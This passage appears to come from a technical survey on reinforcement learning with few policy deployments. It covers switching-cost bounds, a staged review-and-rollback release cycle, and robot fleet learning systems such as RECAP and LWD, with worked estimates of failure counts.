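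This variety lowers performance. In the first deployment, 624 of the 625 sequences fail within four stages. Conservative exploration, which limits the return an agent may lose while learning, would forbid most of those trials or spread them over many more episodes. The bounds measure only the number of policy changes, not the failures between them. Huang and colleagues mention a safe version of the problem but leave even its definition open.

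They also give algorithms that nearly match the bounds by exploring one time step after another. The version for arbitrary policies needs $H$ deployments, but its batches grow if some features are hard to reach. The version for deterministic policies can use more deployments to reduce the data it needs. With about $2dH$ deployments, it needs on the order of $H^9d^6/\varepsilon^4$ episodes in each. With $6dH$, it needs $H^5d^{3.6}/\varepsilon^{2.4}$. For $d = 5$, $H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, tripling the deployments from about 100 to 300 cuts each batch from 16 trillion episodes to 33 million. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, and no robot could collect either amount, so the formula only shows that batches shrink as deployments increase.

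The lower bounds assume the agent starts without data. A pretrained policy that completes 18 of the 20 stages would leave only two to explore. Huang and colleagues note that fewer deployments can be enough under extra assumptions, such as starting states that cover the whole task. An offline dataset that reaches the later stages would probably help in the same way.

### Low switching cost

Related theoretical work bounds cumulative regret while also counting policy changes, a count known as the switching cost. A common technique is to change the policy only when the amount of data has doubled since the last change. In the simplest version, the policy changes after episodes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, or about 20 times in a million episodes.

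Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost*, reduced this further for tasks with $S$ states and $A$ actions. Over $T$ steps, their algorithm has

$$\text{regret } \tilde{O}\big(\sqrt{H^4S^2AT}\big) \quad\text{with}\quad O(HSA\log\log T) \text{ policy changes.}$$

They prove that any algorithm whose regret grows only with $\sqrt{T}$ needs this order of policy changes. The double logarithm of a million is only about 4 in base 2, but $HSA$ is 5,000 with 10 steps, 100 states and 5 actions, so the bound allows more than 20,000 changes.

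For linear tasks, *A Provably Efficient Algorithm for Linear Markov Decision Process* (2021) needs $O(dH\log K)$ policy changes over $K$ episodes, a bound that depends on the number of features instead of the number of states and actions. *Logarithmic Switching Cost in Reinforcement Learning beyond Linear MDPs* (2023) extends this kind of result to a broader class of tasks, but regret includes a term that grows in proportion to $K$ if the features describe the task imperfectly. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (2022) needs only $O(H + \log\log K)$ batches. This is far below Qiao and colleagues' minimum, presumably because the two results allow different kinds of policies, as in Huang and colleagues' analysis.

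Keeping a policy for longer hurts performance more when the task changes. In *Near-Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Switching Costs* (2023), an adversary can change the losses over time, and every policy change adds a penalty. The sum of regret and these penalties grows at least as fast as $T^{2/3}$. For a million steps that is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{T}$, again ignoring constants.

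Huang and colleagues object that in low-switching algorithms, the timing of each policy change depends on the data. With doubling, half of the 20 changes fall within the first thousand or so episodes. An organization that needs two weeks to review a policy can't follow that schedule, even though there are few changes in total.

### A staged release

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical challenges, describes a system's lifetime as a repeated cycle of deployment, offline analysis and redeployment. If every deployed policy stays fixed until the next review, the cycle could work as follows:

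1. **Collect.** Run the approved policy unchanged and record every episode with its outcome and policy version. Any deliberate exploration is part of what the reviewers approved.
2. **Retrain.** Train a candidate offline on the old and new data. Keep the approved policy's weights.
3. **Evaluate.** Test the frozen candidate in simulation and on supervised equipment, and compare its return, its worst episodes and its safety costs with those of the approved policy.
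4. **Release to a small share.** Let the candidate run on a few machines while the rest keep the approved policy.
5. **Expand or roll back.** Extend the release if the results hold up, and otherwise restore the approved policy. The candidate's failures remain useful as training data.

Suppose 100 robots each complete ten episodes a day with a success rate of 90 percent, and the candidate policy's true success rate is 80 percent. Running the candidate on only five robots causes five extra failures a day, instead of the 100 it would cause on all the robots. A test like the one for classifying a pretrained policy detects the drop after about 70 episodes, which take the five robots about a day and a half.

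Small differences take much longer to detect. If the candidate's rate is 89 percent, the test needs about 5,700 episodes, or nearly four months on five robots. The test can also miss rare faults. A fault that occurs once in a thousand episodes has a 93 percent chance of not appearing in the first 70. A wider release then exposes more robots to the fault, and rolling back stops further failures but can't undo the damage already done.

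### RECAP: robot policies retrained in rounds

The robotics company Physical Intelligence used this kind of cycle, without the staged release, to improve vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) calls the method RECAP. In each round, robots attempt the task, and in some episodes a human operator takes over to correct mistakes. People label each episode as a success or failure. A value network then learns to predict the number of steps left until success, and its predictions show which actions made progress.

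Suppose the network predicts 200 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 130. The robot has made 70 steps of progress in 50 steps, so the action has an advantage of 20. RECAP marks actions above a chosen threshold as positive and the rest as negative, and it always marks human corrections as positive. The policy learns to imitate all the actions, with each action's mark as an additional input. At deployment, the program sets this input to positive.

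The policy therefore learns from failures without imitating them, and it doesn't directly maximize the estimated value of untried actions. Each round restarts from the original pretrained model and trains on all the task data collected so far, because Amin and colleagues found this helped avoid drift over several rounds. PROTO's moving anchor, by contrast, lets small changes accumulate.

The table shows the data and outcomes, with throughput measured as successful completions per hour.

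| Task | Rounds | Data in each round | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 2 | 300 autonomous episodes | Throughput rose 50 percent, and success passed 90 percent after one round |
| Assemble boxes | 2 | 600 autonomous episodes and 360 with corrections | Throughput fell after the first round and ended at twice its starting level |
| Make espresso | 1 | 414 autonomous episodes and 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, and failures fell by about half |
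| Fold a T-shirt with the collar up | 2 | 600 episodes | 97 percent success |

The box result shows how hard it can be to decide whether to expand or roll back a policy. After the first round, the success rate had improved but throughput had dropped, so a reviewer judging by throughput would have rejected a policy that one judging by success rate would have kept. Amin and colleagues continued, and both measures improved in the second round. Reviewers should therefore choose the deciding measure before seeing the results.

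It is unclear how much human corrections contributed in two of the tasks. The paper's appendix calls the 600 box episodes demonstrations, and it lists correction episodes for the collar task, although the main text describes that experiment as having none. The shirts-and-shorts task used no corrections, so it is the clearest evidence that robots can improve from their own attempts.

RECAP also depends on people to label outcomes and reset the workspace. Exploration comes mostly from randomness in the policy and from the corrections. This can work when the starting policy is already reasonable, but a large batch of similar attempts may contain no example of a better method. Amin and colleagues retrained in rounds for convenience and consider continuous updating a promising next step.

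### Updating continually across a fleet

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that cycles of collecting data, training and redeploying adapt a policy too slowly. Their system, LWD, runs one shared policy on 16 two-armed robots that restock groceries, make drinks and pack shoes. A central computer trains the policy on old and new data together and sends the robots an updated version every 50 training steps. Human operators can intervene during an episode, but nobody reviews each update.

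After four hours, or about 60 robot-hours of data, LWD's average score was 0.95 on eight tasks. On the four long tasks, which take three to five minutes each, it scored 0.91. The same system scored 0.79 after offline training alone, so the online phase helped. The researchers' own version of RECAP scored 0.77, but it used a different learning algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show how much of LWD's lead came from frequent updates. The long-task scores give partial credit for completed steps, so they are not success rates.

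*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports updates across as many as 96 robots. Its method trains the policy to imitate only successful episodes and uses failures to select which parts of those episodes to train on more often. When a robot fails, the program takes up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end and finds the ten successful episodes with the most similar passages. Those passages are then used more often in training. After an initial phase with human demonstrations and corrections, people only label outcomes and reset the robots.

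On a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2 to 98.3 percent. Each rate comes from 120 trials on two robots that had collected no training data. Testing on such robots is a good model for the evaluation step in a staged release. Still, with two failures in 120 trials, the true failure rate could be about 5 percent. During training, robots update at different times and may run different versions of the policy, so an operator would need to know which version controlled each episode to trace a fault or roll back an update.

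Whether rounds or continual updates cause fewer failures depends on how often an update goes wrong. Suppose the fleet of 100 robots fails in 100 of its 1,000 daily episodes, and retraining on one day's data would halve that. Waiting two weeks for a reviewed update results in 700 avoidable failures, while updating after a day results in 50. But if the fleet then updates daily without review, a bad update might cause 400 extra failures before the next one replaces it. If 5 percent of the 14 updates are bad, they add 280 failures on average, for a total of 330. Continual updating causes fewer failures as long as less than about 12 percent of updates are bad.

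This calculation assumes that a review catches every bad update and that all failures are equally serious. Frequent updates may be the better choice if the worst outcome is a dropped package, but if a bad update could injure someone, the average number of failures is the wrong basis for the decision. An operator could also combine the two approaches by updating continually on a few supervised robots, which would learn quickly from their errors, and releasing a frozen copy to the rest of the fleet only after it passes the tests.
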